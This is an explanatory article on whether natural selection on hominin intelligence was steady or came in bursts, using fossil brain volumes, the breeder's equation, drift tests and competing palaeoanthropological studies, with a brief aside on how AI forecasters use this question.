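# Was evolutionary pressure on human intelligence constant, or did it come in bursts?

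## What would it mean for the pressure on intelligence to be constant?

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Over about three million years, brain volume roughly tripled in the hominins that led to living people. Their technology changed far more, from chipped stones to spacecraft, and most of that change came very late. Palaeoanthropologists disagree about whether natural selection for intelligence was steady throughout or came in phases. They disagree partly because intelligence can't be measured directly from fossils, and partly because people use the word "constant" for at least three different claims.

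Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring survive. Helpful variants then become more common with each generation. An individual's fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring it leaves, and selection on a trait is the link between that trait and fitness. Suppose that adults with a good memory for waterholes raise 2.1 children on average and everyone else raises 2.0. There is then selection on memory, and if children inherit some of their parents' ability to remember, average memory will slowly improve over the generations.

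Selection pressure on cognition is how strongly differences in cognitive ability within a population affect the number of surviving offspring. Selection can change a trait's average or hold it steady by weeding out both extremes. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, interprets long periods of little change as a sign of such stabilizing selection, so a lack of change in the fossil record doesn't necessarily mean that selection was absent. Averages also drift by chance, especially in small populations, without any selection on the trait.

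### Seven million years in outline

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* uses differences in DNA to estimate that the human and chimpanzee lines split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The oldest fossil proposed as a hominin, *Sahelanthropus* from Chad, is about seven million years old, so either the split came earlier than the genomes suggest or *Sahelanthropus* does not belong on the human side.

Researchers usually measure the size of fossil brains by endocranial volume, the volume of the braincase. The figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), which gives an average of 405 millilitres for living chimpanzees.

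| Hominin | Approximate date | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 million or more to 1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* (Turkana, Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 | 15 |
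| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | at least 175,000 to about 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age fossils | species present by 230,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

*Australopithecus* walked upright and had a brain only a little larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus*, in the broad sense, had nearly modern body proportions and was among the first hominins to live outside Africa. *Homo heidelbergensis* is the best-known name for the people of the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 770,000 to 130,000 years ago), who may be the ancestors of both Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Specialists disagree about these names. Tattersall and colleagues call the early African skulls *Homo ergaster* and doubt that *habilis* belongs in *Homo*, while others would merge several of these species.

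The overall rise in cranial capacity does not depend on their taxonomy, though. In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, Weber (2023) sorted 193 fossils into three broad groups and got averages of 454 ml for everything before *Homo*, 1,012 ml for *Homo* up to the Middle Pleistocene, and 1,443 ml for Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. The samples cannot support much confidence about the detail. For example, only four skulls represent almost a million years of *Australopithecus afarensis*.

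### Three claims under one word

Calling the pressure constant may mean, first, that evolution worked the same way throughout. Genes mutated, parents passed them on, and some individuals left more offspring than others, all without foresight. This is the least controversial of the three claims, but some people dispute it. Weber argues that culture became a second system of inheritance, faster than genes and sometimes deliberate, and that *Homo* therefore stopped evolving the way other animals do.

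A second claim is that the total amount of selection stayed the same. This would mean that inherited differences between individuals affected fitness about as much two million years ago as they did two hundred thousand years ago, counting every cause together (infection, hunger, predators, competition for mates).

The third claim concerns how much of that total fell on cognition. In a hypothetical population, inherited differences produce ten units of selection in all. In an early period, disease resistance accounts for six of them, strength and running for three, and cognition for one. Later, the hominins have better weapons and live in larger groups, so strength matters less, planning matters more, and cognition accounts for four units. Selection on cognition has quadrupled, even though the process has the same character as before and the total is still ten.

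The claim that matters for the argument can be called the constant-pressure premise: selection on hominin cognition stayed about equally strong over the period in question. It concerns the total multiplied by cognition's share, and the first claim does nothing to establish it. Evolution can be the same blind process from beginning to end while the premise is badly wrong. (The division into shares is itself a simplification. Tattersall and colleagues point out that single genes typically influence many traits, so that favouring one attribute may well come at the cost of others. Real selection does not come in separate parcels.)

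### Rate, returns and selection

Even a firm answer about the pressure would not settle how fast intelligence should have risen, because the same pressure can achieve more at one time than at another. It helps to split the speed of improvement into two factors:

**rate of improvement = returns on selection × selection applied**

Returns on selection are the improvement in cognitive ability per unit of selection on that ability. The equation is therefore true by definition for any improvement caused by selection, though it doesn't cover chance drift. It explains nothing by itself, but with it, anyone who sees a speed-up has to say which factor changed.

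An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. One unit of selection here means that an individual one standard deviation above average in ability leaves one percent more surviving offspring than an average individual. Ability is measured in points on an imaginary scale. In the early period, selection is 1 unit, and each unit raises ability by 2 points per thousand generations. Later, ability rises by 20 points per thousand generations.

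| Period | Selection applied | Returns per unit | Points per 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Later, if selection grew | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Later, if returns grew | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Later, if both grew | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Later, if selection fell | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |

The record of improvement would look the same in all four later rows, including the last, where ability rises sharply while selection on it halves. Both kinds of change are plausible. Selection might grow because a new way of life, such as cooperative hunting, rewards clever individuals more. Returns might grow because a small genetic change improves ability more in a brain that can already handle language.

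Researchers nevertheless draw conclusions about pressure from rates of change. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that brains grew relative to bodies within individual hominin species, and grew faster in the more recent ones. Püschel commented in Big Think's *How early human brains expanded over time* that the variation suggests "different intensities and durations of selective pressures". That may be right, but the team estimated rates of change in brain size, and constant pressure would also have produced faster growth in the later species if the same pressure had a larger effect over time. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, about what large brains were good for at different times or about the marks that selection leaves in DNA.

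### Continuous and abrupt

Whether a tenfold speed-up is a sudden jump depends on the trend before it. Progress is continuous when it follows its earlier trend and abrupt when it jumps far above that trend in a short time. Continuous progress can still be very fast. A quantity that doubles every year is following its trend even when the yearly increase becomes alarming.

A gradual change can look sudden in the fossil record. Weber gives the example of information technology, which advanced over the last hundred years through many small achievements. An archaeologist digging it up 40,000 years from now would see a single giant leap, because the surviving traces would be too few and too coarsely dated to show the steps. Fossil skulls have the same problem. Gingerich works with a dating error of about 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations of 25 years each, so a change that took 2,000 generations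 could look instantaneous, even though it was gradual by any ordinary standard.

Forecasters of artificial intelligence took up the question because human evolution is the only known case in which a search process produced general intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has treated it as a case of steady pressure producing a sudden gain in ability, which would make a jump in AI more plausible. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* summarises a 2018 argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that evolution began selecting for the abilities that set humans apart only late. If he is right, the human case is much weaker evidence about AI.

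### Reading intelligence from what survives

The quantity in the equation is cognitive ability, which no one has measured in an extinct species. Researchers instead use proxies: braincase volume, the tools and other objects hominins left behind, and genes.

Tools are the most direct evidence of what hominins could do, but Weber observes that there is no metric for comparing an early hand axe with an ivory figurine from tens of thousands of years ago. Tools also reflect what a group has learned as well as what its members can work out alone, so technology can improve enormously while brains stay the same. By Weber's account, simple stone tools appear hundreds of thousands of years before any evidence that brains had begun to expand. Genes are more direct evidence of selection, because a variant that spread quickly leaves a trace in the DNA around it, but it is much harder to establish how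 the variant affected the thinking of its first carriers.

Brain volume is useful because it can be measured, and estimates are available for most of the seven million years. These estimates are less precise than they look. Many skulls have to be reconstructed before anyone can measure them, and the result can also depend on the method. Tattersall and colleagues mention a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital scan.

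Bodies also grew. In *Human Ancestors Suddenly Got Bigger Around 2 Million Years Ago*, Scott reports an analysis of 386 fossils in which *Australopithecus* averaged about 40 kilograms, while *Homo ergaster* and *Homo erectus* regularly reached 60 or more. Bigger animals tend to have bigger brains without being cleverer, so some of the rise in brain size from 446 to 825 ml went with a larger body. This is why researchers are interested in relative brain size, which is brain size adjusted for body size. The adjustment requires judgement because it depends on how large a brain one expects for a given body, and the body is missing for most fossil skulls.

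Brain volume also doesn't show how many neurons a brain had or how they were connected, and a braincase preserves only the brain's outer shape. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml, smaller than the *Australopithecus* average. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that the species made sophisticated tools. The Ice Age people in the table had brains about 170 ml larger than those of living people, but few would conclude that they were more intelligent.

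Among living people, brain volume is weakly correlated with intelligence. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging reported a correlation of 0.51 with test scores (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), but most later studies found weaker ones. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 for healthy people, which means that differences in volume account for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. When they reran the analysis under every combination of choices they considered reasonable, they got values from 0.10 to 0.37. They regard their estimate as an upper limit because journals publish strong results more readily than weak ones.

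Better intelligence tests show a stronger link between brain volume and intelligence, so some psychologists put the true correlation nearer 0.40. When Pietschnig and colleagues applied the same selection for better tests to the larger body of data, they got 0.34. A newer pooled analysis, *Brain maps of general cognitive function*, found an association of about 0.18 between general cognitive ability and the total volume of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Group averages in intelligence do not match brain volume either. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* notes that men and women differ substantially in brain size but very little, if at all, in mean intelligence.

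Intelligence scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, or about 14.6 among people with the same brain volume. In one of the samples Gingerich uses, brain volume among living people has a standard deviation of roughly 124 ml. At a correlation of 0.24, a difference of that size corresponds to an average difference of between three and four points in intelligence scores.

This ratio cannot, however, be applied to earlier species. The average *Australopithecus afarensis* had a brain some 880 ml smaller than the average living person's. At three to four points per 124 ml, that is a deficit of about 26 points, which would give an animal with a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's a score in the seventies, within the range of living humans. That result is absurd, so the weak correlation among living people does not show that the tripling of the brain was unimportant. But it also means that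 no one can convert millilitres of fossil braincase into units of intelligence, so a graph of brain volume against time does not by itself give the left-hand side of the equation.

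## How is past selection measured, and can steady selection produce sudden change?

Brain volume is a poor stand-in for intelligence, but fossils preserve it, and biologists can use a trait's rate of change to work out how much selection the change would have needed. The change in hominin brain volume would have needed surprisingly little selection on average over more than three million years. Nearly constant selection could produce the same average as selection that fluctuated widely.

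### From selection to change

The basic tool is the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict what they will get by choosing which individuals reproduce:

**response = heritability × selection differential**

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average among the individuals that reproduce and its average in their whole generation before selection. Heritability is the fraction of that gap that reappears in the offspring. Suppose adult brains average 1,000 ml and the adults who leave offspring average 1,010 ml. If heritability is 0.5, the next generation will average 1,005 ml. The other half of the parents' advantage came from causes they do not pass on, such as good food in childhood.

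The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1949 that biologists measure evolutionary change in standard deviations, so that they could compare changes in teeth with changes in brains. The unit named after him, the haldane, is a change of one standard deviation per generation. In living people, the standard deviation for brains is about 10 percent of brain volume, and Gingerich assumes the same percentage for earlier hominins.

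A straight line through his 233 fossils rises by 13.3 standard deviations in 3.19 million years, or 127,600 generations of 25 years. The required selection follows in two steps:

- 13.3 ÷ 127,600 ≈ 0.0001 standard deviations per generation
- 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 (an assumed heritability) ≈ 0.0002 standard deviations of selection differential

This is a tiny amount. If fitness rose evenly with brain size, a person one standard deviation above average would have about 0.02 percent more surviving children than an average person, or one extra child for every 5,000.

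Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, expressed such figures as the smallest share of each generation that would have to die or fail to breed to produce the change. The share is smallest when selection removes only the individuals at one extreme. For hominin brains, his formula puts the cut-off 3.9 standard deviations below the average, which removes the smallest-brained 1 in 20,000. In a population with 10,000 births per generation, that is one individual every 50 years. This is still strong selection compared with what Lande calculated for extinct horses, where the fastest change he examined in their teeth required removing only two individuals per million.

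The calculation assumes that all the change was genetic, that all the fossils belong to something close to a single line of descent, and that heritability and variation stayed constant. Lande defends the last assumption with breeding experiments, where both often hold steady while the average moves by several standard deviations, but 13 is a long way to extrapolate. The straight line also exaggerates the growth somewhat, since it implies a brain of about 375 ml at the start. Using the averages for *Australopithecus afarensis* and living people instead gives about 11 standard deviations, which lowers the rate by a fifth. Even with these problems, the average selection would still be weak.

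### Could chance have done it?

If so little selection was enough, perhaps none was needed. The parents of each generation are a limited sample of the population, so their average differs a little from everyone else's by luck, and their children inherit part of the difference. These accidents accumulate as random drift. Lande showed that without selection, the distance a trait has drifted after *t* generations has a standard deviation of

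**√(heritability × *t* ÷ *N*)**

in units of the trait's own standard deviation. *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. It is usually well below the number of individuals alive.

With a heritability of 0.5 and an effective population of 10,000, drift over 127,600 generations produces a change of about 2.5 standard deviations in either direction. The observed change is more than five times that. Lande's test can also give the population size at which drift would have a 5 percent chance of producing a change this large. Here, the effective size would have had to stay at about 1,400 for three million years. For the horse teeth, the corresponding sizes were all 10,000 or more, so Lande could not rule out drift as the cause of the changes.

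Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, ran the test on hominin brains with assumptions more favorable to drift: an effective population of 5,000 and more heritable variation. They used a shorter period, of about 74,000 generations. The change was still 3.4 times the standard deviation expected from drift. In a second model, where new mutations determine the amount of variation, it was 2.1 times, and drift would produce that much growth about 2 percent of the time. The second result is uncertain because the mutation figure comes from body measurements in mice. Selection still looks much more likely than drift as the main explanation, though the margin is not as overwhelming as in the simplest calculation.

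Selection this weak outweighs drift only over many generations. With an effective population of 10,000, chance typically moves the average by 0.007 standard deviations in a single generation, some 70 times the response to selection. But a steady response grows in proportion to time, while drift grows only with the square root of time because its steps keep cancelling. Selection overtakes drift after about 4,600 generations, or 115,000 years. A biologist who followed a hominin population for a century could not have detected this selection.

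Rejecting drift shows that selection acted at some point on brain size or on something that varied with it. Lande warns that selection may not have driven every part of a trend, and Roseman and Auerbach say that the drift test does not show which conditions of life linked large brains to more offspring. The test also does not show whether that link was constant.

### Why short intervals give high rates

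The rate of 0.0001 is an average over the whole record. Over a single generation, Gingerich infers a rate of 0.152 standard deviations, almost 1,500 times higher. If the hominin brain had grown steadily at that rate, its entire growth would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years.

No one has measured hominin brains in successive generations, so this figure is an extrapolation. For almost every pair of dates in the record, Gingerich divided the difference in brain volume by the time between the dates, then plotted these rates against the length of the interval. The intervals ran from 20 to 127,600 generations, and he extended the trend back to an interval of one generation.

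Rates fall as the interval lengthens because an evolutionary rate measures only net change. If a population's average rises for 50 generations and falls back over the next 50, a biologist who samples every 50 generations will record two episodes of change, and one who samples every 100 will record none. How steeply the rates fall therefore depends on how the trait was moving. If it moves steadily in one direction, the rate is the same over any interval. If it wanders at random, an interval 100 times longer gives a rate 10 times lower. If it fluctuates around a fixed value, the rate is 100 times lower. In Gingerich's full series, the rate over an interval 100 times longer is about 27 times lower, which falls between random wandering and fluctuation around a fixed value.

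If the steps were as large as 0.152, a random walk would typically end 54 standard deviations from where it began, four times as far as hominin brains actually changed. Something must then have kept the steps from adding up, and the most obvious explanation is stabilizing selection.

Measurement error could also explain the high short-term rates. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, point out that errors in measuring a trait do not shrink when two samples are close together in time, so dividing the same error by a shorter interval gives a higher rate. They tested this on five collections of data, from DNA changes to extinctions, by shuffling the amounts of change at random among the time intervals. This removed any real connection between change and time, but the rates still fell as the intervals got longer. In the largest collection,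 with 5,886 rates, their model explained 86.9 percent of the variation in the real data, and a version fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 percent.

The hominin record was not one of their five collections, but it is vulnerable to the objection because many of its dates have only one or two skulls. Two people picked at random from the same population differ in brain volume by about 1.1 standard deviations on average. If their skulls came from dates 20 generations apart, the apparent rate of change would be 0.056 standard deviations per generation, even if the population had not changed.

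Gingerich's own results depend heavily on how the data are treated. He also grouped the fossils into 100,000-year periods, to match the precision of their dates, and then smoothed the averages.

| Treatment of the fossils | Inferred change per generation (SD) | Time to cover 13.3 SD at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Every date kept separate | 0.152 | about 90 generations |
| Grouped by 100,000 years | 0.009 | about 1,500 generations |
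| Grouped and smoothed | 0.003 | about 4,000 generations |
| One straight line | 0.0001 | 127,600 generations |

Each treatment removes noise, but also any real fluctuations shorter than the groups. The choice of grouping also affects the four phases of growth and stasis that Gingerich identifies. He finds it reassuring that 0.152 almost exactly matches the median of 814 rates from field studies of living species, but noise can inflate those rates too, so the match is weaker support than it looks. The 0.152 figure is best treated as a sign of how quickly hominin brains could have changed, rather than a measurement of their actual rate of change.

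There is better evidence that strong selection can produce little change in the long run. *Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories* recounts how dark moths replaced pale ones when industrial smoke made the dark ones harder to see, and how the pale ones returned when the air cleared. A comparison of the moths before and after this episode would have found little change. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* calculates from typical values for the strength of selection and for heritable variation that a trait would double in size in 770 generations if both stayed constant. With the same values, it would triple in about 1,200 generations, or 30,000 years. Hominin brains took about a hundred times as long to triple. Either selection for larger brains was unusually weak, or selection acted in other directions most of the time.

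### Smooth trends from uneven selection

Strong selection that keeps reversing direction can produce a slow trend. If selection favoured larger brains in 501 generations out of every 1,000, with a differential of 0.1 standard deviations, and favoured smaller ones just as strongly in the other 499, the average differential would be 0.0002, which matches the fossil trend. Selection in each generation would be 500 times stronger than that average, but fossils with dating errors of around 4,000 generations would show only a slow, continuous rise. We therefore can't use the fossil trend to tell this history from one in which the differential was 0.0002 all along.

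In a more realistic version, the optimum brain size moves. Most environments have an optimum because a larger brain needs more energy to grow and maintain, and a smaller one works less well. Selection pulls the population towards that size. In Lande's model the pull is proportional to the population's distance from the optimum, so a population falls behind a moving optimum only until the pull is strong enough for it to keep up. With fairly gentle selection (a fitness curve ten times as wide as the spread of brain sizes) and an optimum rising at the long-run hominin rate, the population would trail by 0.02 standard deviations, or about 3 ml for people with 1,400 ml brains.

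Once the population is keeping pace with the optimum, average brain size increases as fast as the optimum does. If the penalty for having the wrong brain size became four times as severe, the population would follow the optimum more closely, but the trend would continue at the same rate. The reason the optimum was rising could also change, say from one way of getting food to another, without leaving a kink in the graph. If the optimum fluctuated from century to century while slowly rising, average brain size would fluctuate much less.

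Roseman and Auerbach think a shifting optimum, which is also a standard way of interpreting fossils, fits the hominin record better than long evolution towards a distant fixed one. Ergon (2025), in *Adaptive Peak Tracking as Explanation of Sparse Fossil Data*, argues that species which last for millions of years must have tracked their optimum well, so a fossil trait is largely a record of where the optimum was. On that view, steady growth in brain size means the demands on brains rose steadily, which is different from selection always being equally strong.

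Optima can shift abruptly. According to *Convergence in the size and frequency of macroevolutionary peak-shifts*, vertebrate species tend to stay within narrow bounds for up to about a million years while following local movements of the optimum, and larger differences build up through rare but substantial shifts. A burst of brain growth may therefore have occurred because the best brain size suddenly became much larger, but a burst can also occur when selection has not changed.

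### How one mutation spreads

The breeder's equation deals in averages and says nothing about individual genes. For a single new mutation, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives two standard approximations. If carriers leave 1 + *s* surviving offspring for every one left by others, then:

- the chance that the mutation eventually spreads to everyone is about 2*s*
- if it does, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm

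A mutation with a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population. Most such mutations disappear, nearly always while only a few individuals carry them. One that succeeds takes about 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to spread (2 × 13.1 ÷ 0.03, where 13.1 is the natural logarithm of 500,000). Halving the advantage halves the chance of success and doubles the time. When the advantage is far smaller than one divided by the effective population size, selection has little effect, and the mutation spreads or disappears by chance.

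Even constant selection produces uneven change. In the simplest model, the mutation has a 3 percent advantage throughout and takes about 875 generations to spread through the population. It spends about 364 generations rising from a single copy to one-tenth of the population, about 146 rising from one-tenth to nine-tenths, and another 364 reaching the rest. Most of the change therefore happens in a sixth of the time.

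This kind of burst would not show up in fossil brains. The fast part lasts less than 4,000 years, and if many genes each have a small effect on a trait, their separate surges overlap to produce a steady rise. For a burst to be visible over hundreds of thousands of years, something must hold back many genes at once or give one change an unusually large effect.

### Bursts from steady selection

One such cause is a mutation that helps only when others are already in place. Yudkowsky describes a chain in which mutation B is useful only to individuals who have A, and C only to those who have both. Selection cannot do much for B until A is common, or for C until A and B are. Each mutation may also take a long time to appear. If B arises once every 100 generations and succeeds 6 percent of the time, a successful copy will take about 1,700 generations on average to turn up, and it then has to spread.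 If A and B improve thinking slightly and C improves it a great deal, ability would rise slowly for thousands of generations and then sharply, even if clever individuals had the same advantage in offspring all along.

The same dependence between mutations can also slow evolution down, which is mainly how Yudkowsky uses it. He thinks selection on hominin brains probably did intensify, but that human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains partly because evolution had to work through a long series of dependent steps. Such a series produces a burst only if a late mutation matters much more than the early ones.

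Thresholds could also make steady selection produce sudden change. Sometimes a poor design lies between two good ones, such as teeth suited to browsing on leaves and teeth suited to grazing on grass. Selection then pushes a population back towards the design it already has. Lande (1985), in *Expected time for random genetic drift of a population*, found that such a population is likely to stay near its original design for a very long time. According to his earlier paper, if chance does carry the population past the poor design, selection moves it to the other good one comparatively quickly. The fossils would show a long standstill followed by a sudden shift, even though the advantages and disadvantages of each design stayed the same.

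This explanation is doubtful for a large species, because even very weak selection usually keeps a population from crossing a gap of more than a few standard deviations unless its effective size is below a few hundred. It is more plausible for a small, isolated group, which might cross the gap and later replace the rest of the species.

A threshold can also arise because a task requires a minimum level of ability. Suppose that a technique requires holding five steps in mind, and that a population's average capacity climbs steadily from four steps to five, with a standard deviation of 0.3. At the beginning, about one person in 2,300 can manage the technique. Halfway through the climb, 5 percent can, and at the end, half the population can. The ability has improved steadily, but an archaeologist would find no sign of the technique for a long time and then find widespread evidence of it.

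Finally, steady selection can produce sudden change when a constraint on the population's response is removed. In the simplest case, the breeder's equation applies and heritability rises. Suppose the selection differential is always 0.0002, but heritability is only 0.05 for the first 100,000 generations because the population has few useful genetic differences to select from. Brain size increases by one standard deviation. Then new mutations, or interbreeding with another population, raise heritability to 0.5. Over the next 27,600 generations, brain size increases by 2.8 standard deviations, ten times as fast as before.

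Limits set by food are harder to classify. Perhaps cleverer individuals always had an advantage, but the extra food a bigger brain needed cancelled it out until the diet improved. Brains would then start to grow although the benefit of intelligence had not changed. Under the breeder's equation, which includes only the net effect of brain size on the number of offspring, selection would have risen from zero. Pressure would have been constant only if it were defined by the benefit alone.

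## Did hominin brains grow steadily or in bursts?

Fossil brains give only modest support for a sudden rise in ability. Hominin brains grew little before about two million years ago, then faster, then probably more slowly, and then faster again during the last 700,000 years or so. Even at its fastest, growth was probably only a few times the long-run average rate. Specialists still disagree about whether the slowdown was real, and about whether brains grew within species or mostly when larger-brained species replaced smaller-brained ones.

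The dispute goes back to 1977, when the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge defended their theory of punctuated equilibrium. The theory holds that species change little for most of their existence and that most evolution happens in short episodes, when one species splits from another. Cronin and colleagues argued in 1981 that hominin brains grew gradually, but Hofman claimed in 1983 that they fitted the punctuated pattern. Lee and Wolpoff argued for gradual growth again in 2003, and their view comes closest to the constant-pressure premise. As Püschel and colleagues describe it, a single weak pressure pushed brain size upwards everywhere, at the same strength, for the whole period.

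Godfrey and Jacobs concluded in 1981 that the fossils were not enough to determine whether brain growth was gradual, self-reinforcing, or punctuated. Researchers have found more fossils since then but still disagree, and have even reached opposite conclusions about whether brains grew within the same species.

One difficulty is that punctuated equilibrium combines two claims, that change comes in pulses and that the pulses come when species split. Either could be true without the other. A single species could stay the same for half a million years and then change quickly without splitting, and a steady trend could continue through a dozen splits.

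### Four studies of much the same fossils

Four recent studies cover most of the available skulls. *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent* (Du, Zipkin and colleagues, 2018) used 94 of them, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *The progressive evolution of human brain size* (2018). Earlier sections drew on the other three, by Gingerich, Weber, and Püschel and colleagues.

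| Study | Skulls | Period | Brain size | Species | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 94 | 3.2–0.5 million years ago | Absolute | Pooled, then split into lineages | Gradual increase |
| Gingerich | 233 | 3.2 million years ago to the present | Absolute | One broad line leading to living people | Two standstills, each followed by growth |
| Weber | 193 | 7.3 million to 10,000 years ago | Absolute | Pooled | Pace changes 2.1 million and 113,000 years ago |
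| Püschel and colleagues | 285 | 7 million years ago to the end of the Ice Age | Relative to body size | Kept separate | Growth within species, faster in later ones |

These results look contradictory, but several of the contradictions come from the choices in the middle columns.

### A trend or four phases?

Du and colleagues grouped their skulls into periods of 200,000 years and compared six models. In three of them, brain size followed one pattern throughout, either staying near a fixed average, wandering at random, or wandering with an upward bias. In the other three, brain size stayed near a fixed average at first, then switched once to a different fixed average, to random wandering, or to wandering with an upward bias. The model with an upward bias throughout fitted best by a wide margin. It still fitted best when the team changed the length of the periods, allowed for dating errors,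 or left out ten badly damaged skulls.

This model, which the team calls gradualism, does not require steady growth. The change from one period to the next is random, and only its average has to be above zero, so brain size can stall for several periods and then rise quickly. None of the six models allowed more than one switch, so the comparison provides little evidence for or against the history Gingerich found, which had two standstills and two periods of growth.

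His four phases are:

- **3.2 to 2.0 million years ago:** stasis
- **2.0 to 1.5 million:** directional increase
- **1.5 to 0.7 million:** stasis
- **0.7 million to 10,000 years ago:** directional increase

Gingerich used smoothed averages of brain size for each 100,000-year period and tested every run of at least five periods. A run counted as stasis if brain size changed significantly less than random wandering would predict, and as directional if it changed significantly more. The boundaries between stasis and growth are uncertain because these runs overlap. Some directional runs begin 2.3 million years ago, but some stasis runs last until 1.7 million years ago. The second stasis could have ended as early as 1.1 million years ago or as late as 400,000 years ago.

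The labels also depend on the width of the periods. The table below gives Gingerich's verdict at three widths and a rough calculation to explain why it changes. The calculation assumes that brains grew at their long-run average pace and that the 233 skulls are spread evenly through time. SD means one standard deviation of brain size.

| Width of each period | Growth per period (SD) | Chance error in each average (SD) | Verdict on the four phases |
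|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | 0.21 | 0.53 | Stasis, random, stasis, random |
| 100,000 years | 0.42 | 0.38 | Stasis, directional, stasis, directional |
| 200,000 years | 0.83 | 0.27 | Random, directional, random, directional |

When skulls are grouped into narrow time periods, each average comes from only three or four of them, and chance differences in which skulls survived outweigh the growth in brain size. The averages jump up and down, which looks like fluctuation around a fixed size. Wider periods include more skulls in each average and more growth between averages, so the trend is easier to see. Depending on the width of the periods, the same fossils can therefore support either stasis or random change before two million years ago, and either random or directional change after it.

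Gingerich's preference for 100,000 years is reasonable, given the precision of the dates, but his significance tests probably make the phases look more certain than they are. He calculated 378 rates of change between pairs of periods and resampled them as if they were independent, although they all come from 28 averages. The smoothing also makes neighbouring averages share data, which biases the result towards directional change.

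The turning points are better supported than the labels. They stay close to 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago in most of Gingerich's analyses. Other researchers had already placed changes at about the same dates using different methods, though with many of the same skulls. Diniz Filho (2019) cites older work that found some stasis in relative brain size between 1.5 and 0.5 million years ago, so the slowdown seems to hold even when body size is taken into account.

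Weber found only two turning points, and just one of them matches Gingerich's. He judged by eye that there were two, then fitted a line with two bends and calculated where they fell. He also measured growth in millilitres, whereas Gingerich and Du's team measured it in proportions. At a growth rate of 4 percent every 100,000 years, a 450 ml brain gains 18 ml in that time and a 1,250 ml brain gains 50 ml, so a steady proportional trend would bend upwards on Weber's scale. His bend at 2.1 million years ago is probably real, since proportional methods find it too. The later one, at 113,000 years ago, is less convincing as a change of pace.

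### How fast were the fast periods?

In Gingerich's long-run trend, brains grew about 4 percent per 100,000 years. Tattersall and colleagues list average brain volumes for particular groups of fossils, which allow a rough comparison. Only large differences mean much, because the dates are midpoints and several of the averages depend on a handful of skulls.

| Place and period | Change in average volume | Growth per 100,000 years |
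|---|---|---|
| Africa, 2.0 to 1.55 million years ago | 461 to 825 ml | 14% |
| Africa, 1.55 to 1.0 million | 825 to 913 ml | 2% |
| Africa and Europe, 1.0 million to 400,000 | 913 to 1,227 ml | 5% |
| Java, 1.15 million to 110,000 | 917 to 1,148 ml | 2% |
| Europe, 450,000 to 110,000 | 1,233 to 1,415 ml | 4% |

Only the growth rate in the first row stands out, at about three times the long-run rate. It is based on the assumption that our ancestors still had brains of 461 ml, the average for *Australopithecus africanus*, two million years ago. If their brains had begun to grow half a million years earlier, the figure would fall to about 6 percent.

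The last row compares fossils from Sima de los Huesos, a cave site in Spain, with the Neanderthals, who probably descended from that population or a related one. Tattersall and colleagues think that very rapid increases quite likely marked the appearance of both groups, but brains grew by 15 percent between the two within a few hundred thousand years, which is almost exactly the long-run average rate. A short leap could have occurred somewhere in the interval, with little growth on either side, but the averages don't require one.

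### Growth within species or replacement of species

The average brain size of all hominins can rise even if no species changes. Suppose two species have brains of 450 and 600 ml, for an average of 525 ml. By the next period, the smaller-brained species has died out and the other's brain has grown to 650 ml. The average has risen by 125 ml, with 50 ml coming from growth within the surviving species and 75 ml from the extinction. In Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*, Andrew Du used the example of a football coach who wants a bigger team. The coach can send the players to the gym, or recruit larger players and cut the smallest.

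Du and colleagues divided the growth of the whole group in this way. Growth within lineages, meaning sequences of ancestors and descendants, made up 88 percent of the total when they recognised fewer species and 64 percent when they recognised more. The share had to be lower with more species because splitting one lineage into two turns some growth within a species into a difference between species.

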